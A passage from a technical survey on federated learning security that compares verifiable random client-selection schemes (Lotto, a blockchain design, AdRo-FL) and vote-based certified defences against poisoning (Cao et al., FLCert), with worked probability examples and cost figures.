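Clients can prevent this attack if they can check that the server drew the sample at random. Recent schemes use verifiable random functions for this check. A client enters a public value and its own secret key into the function and gets a number that looks random, along with a proof. Anyone with the client's public key can use the proof to confirm that the client could not have obtained any other number.

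In *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the public value is the round number. A client may join if its result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below 1.3K/N. This produces about 30% more candidates than the server needs, and the server is supposed to choose K of them at random. It then sends the list to the chosen clients. They check every proof, the size of the sample and the claimed number of clients, and compare signed copies to make sure everyone received the same list. If any check fails, they refuse to take part.

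The server can still cheat in one step by dropping only honest clients when it reduces the candidates to K. This raises the expected share of colluding clients by at most about 30%. If M clients collude with the server, the probability that more than x of them enter the sample is at most

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{M}{i}\,p^i\,(1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad p = \frac{1.3K}{N} .$$

Suppose 1,000 of 200,000 clients collude and the server needs a sample of 200. On average, 1.3 colluding clients become candidates. The chance that more than ten colluding clients enter the sample is about 1.3 in ten million. Without Lotto, the server could fill every place but the victim's with colluding clients.

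In tests with 100 to 700 clients, Jiang and colleagues found that Lotto lengthened a round by less than 10% and added less than 1% to network traffic. With 700 clients and a language model, it added 1.3 megabytes to the server's 6.56 gigabytes per round. The selected clients spent up to about 40% more time on each round, although much of the extra time overlapped with other work.

Lotto also needs a trusted authority to register clients, keep out sybils and issue keys. Jiang and colleagues argue that mass registration is expensive where the authority requires personal identification.

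Nguyen and colleagues' earlier scheme uses a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can alter. The random input comes from recent entries in the ledger, so the server can't choose it freely. Each client computes its own number, which determines whether it qualifies. The server then records a short fingerprint of the list of selected clients on the ledger. If the server leaves out a client that qualified, that client can post its proof on the ledger and force the server to include it.

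Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the blockchain is secure, all honest clients agree on who is in the sample, the share of honest clients in a large sample is close to their share of the population, and the server can't change the chance of selecting a particular honest client by more than a negligible amount.

For a million clients and samples of about 10,000, the server took 5.8 seconds per round to check the proofs, and each client needed 0.03 seconds. The ledger stored only about 0.1 kilobytes over 1,000 rounds. But if disputes forced 1% of the qualifying clients to post a proof, the server's computing fees would be about 80 times the cost of running the scheme without disputes.

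A fair draw keeps the malicious share of the sample close to that of the population, but it doesn't remove malicious clients. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule to limit their influence, and most such rules don't work under secure aggregation, which these selection schemes are meant to protect. The schemes therefore improve clients' privacy but leave the model with little protection from poisoning.

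### Combining a fair draw with choice by usefulness

Training can be faster with Oort and similar rules than with a purely random draw. As a compromise, Lotto has the server first exclude the least useful clients and then draw at random from the rest. In tests with 700 clients, Jiang and colleagues excluded clients in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality. Training reached its target 1.6 to 3.0 times as fast as with a purely random draw, and at least about as fast as with Oort.

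This compromise also limits what a malicious client can gain by reporting a high loss. If the server excludes 20% of clients, a client that lies can avoid exclusion and raise its chance of selection from K/N to K/(0.8N), a 25% increase. In the earlier Oort example, lying could multiply a client's chance by up to 16.

Clients can verify how many clients remain, but not which ones the server excluded. In the worst case, the server excludes only honest clients. If 5% of clients collude and the server excludes 20%, the colluding share rises to 6.25%. If it excludes 75%, the share rises to 20%.

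In *AdRo-FL*, Hossain, Aljoby and colleagues (2025) try to make the exclusion of clients verifiable too. Each client computes and signs a usefulness score based on its loss, gradient size and share of the data. The server publishes the ranked scores with their signatures, so any client can check that the server hasn't altered a score. The top 80% of clients then enter a verifiable draw. The paper reports training up to 1.85 times as fast as with insecure selection methods, and accuracy up to 1.06 times as high.

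A signature proves who sent a score but not that the score is true, so malicious clients can still lie to stay in the top 80%. Checking signatures also requires a lot of data in a large federation. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so a client would need to download about 64 megabytes of signatures per round to check the whole ranking of a million clients. Every client must also train and compute a score before the server knows who will take part.

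Hossain and colleagues criticise Lotto for using the round number as the input to the draw, because an attacker can predict it and look for keys that will win in future rounds. The authority that issues Lotto's keys makes this harder, though an attacker could still register many identities and keep those with winning keys. AdRo-FL instead uses the list of top scores as the input. This may create a new weakness, because the server sees the honest clients' scores before it publishes the list. Clients colluding with the server could try slightly different scores until the draw selects unusually many of them. AdRo-FL's published security argument doesn't cover this possibility.

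For federations of organisations, AdRo-FL uses a simpler rule without a random draw. A trusted coordinator in each organisation lets its clients take part only if the server has selected at least C of them, so the server can never see the sum of updates from fewer than C of an organisation's clients. Hossain and colleagues recommend setting C to at least two more than the number of clients that might collude. If each client has a 30% chance of colluding, they calculate that C = 12 keeps the risk of having fewer than two honest clients below 1%, but by their formula C = 7 is enough.

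The minimum doesn't stop the two-round attack, although the paper claims it does. With C = 2, the server can select three clients from the same organisation in one round and only two of them in the next. Both selections satisfy the rule, and the difference between the sums still exposes the third client. To stop the attack, the coordinator would also have to compare samples across rounds.

### Training many models and taking a vote

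A server can limit how many models each malicious client can influence, instead of trying to keep such clients out. Cao, Jia and Gong proposed this in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021). The server trains many global models, each with its own random group of k clients, and classifies an input by taking the label that the models predict most often.

A model trained only by honest clients is the same whether or not there are malicious clients elsewhere in the federation. Attackers can therefore change only the votes of groups that contain at least one of them. If the server trained a model for every possible group of k clients, the affected share would be

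$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-M}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

In the worst case, every affected model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by 2q. If the two labels have vote shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ without an attack, the result can't change as long as

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2q .$$

This certificate holds for any kind of poisoning, including backdoors.

Suppose a federation has 1,000 clients, each group of ten trains a model, and 70% of the models label a picture a cat while 30% label it a dog. With ten malicious clients, q, the share of possible groups that include at least one of them, is 9.6%. The lead of 40 points is greater than 2q, or 19.2 points, so the label is certain to stay "cat". This guarantee holds for up to 21 malicious clients. Even a unanimous vote would be safe against only 66 malicious clients, or 6.6% of the federation.

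Smaller groups tolerate more attackers. With groups of five, a unanimous vote would be safe against 129 malicious clients. But each model would learn from only five clients' data, which would make it less accurate. Uneven data also shrinks the leads in the vote, because models trained on different kinds of data will disagree more often.

The main drawback is the number of models. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten clients from 1,000, so a server can train models for only a random sample of groups and use them to estimate the vote shares. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty, and the lead must be large enough to allow for sampling error. If the server trained 500 models, each client would belong to five groups on average. Every prediction would also require running all 500 models, which would be impractical for large models on a phone.

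*FLCert* (2022) extends the idea with two ways of forming groups. FLCert-P chooses random groups, as in the original method. FLCert-D divides the clients into fixed groups that don't overlap, so each malicious client can change at most one vote. With 1,000 clients in 100 groups of ten and a vote of 70 to 30, FLCert-D could tolerate 19 malicious clients, who could at worst reduce the result to 51 to 49. Random groups could tolerate slightly more, 21, but FLCert-D needs only 100 models, each client trains only one, and the guarantee involves no estimates. With a unanimous vote, FLCert-D would tolerate 49 malicious clients, compared with 66 for random groups.

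Voting also works well with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the updates within each group. However, a sum over ten clients hides each client's update less well than a sum over hundreds.

The certificate guarantees that a limited number of malicious clients can't change a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. An attacker who can easily register fake clients can exceed that limit. In the example with 100 fixed groups, one fake client in each of 20 groups could turn a vote of 70 to 30 into a tie.
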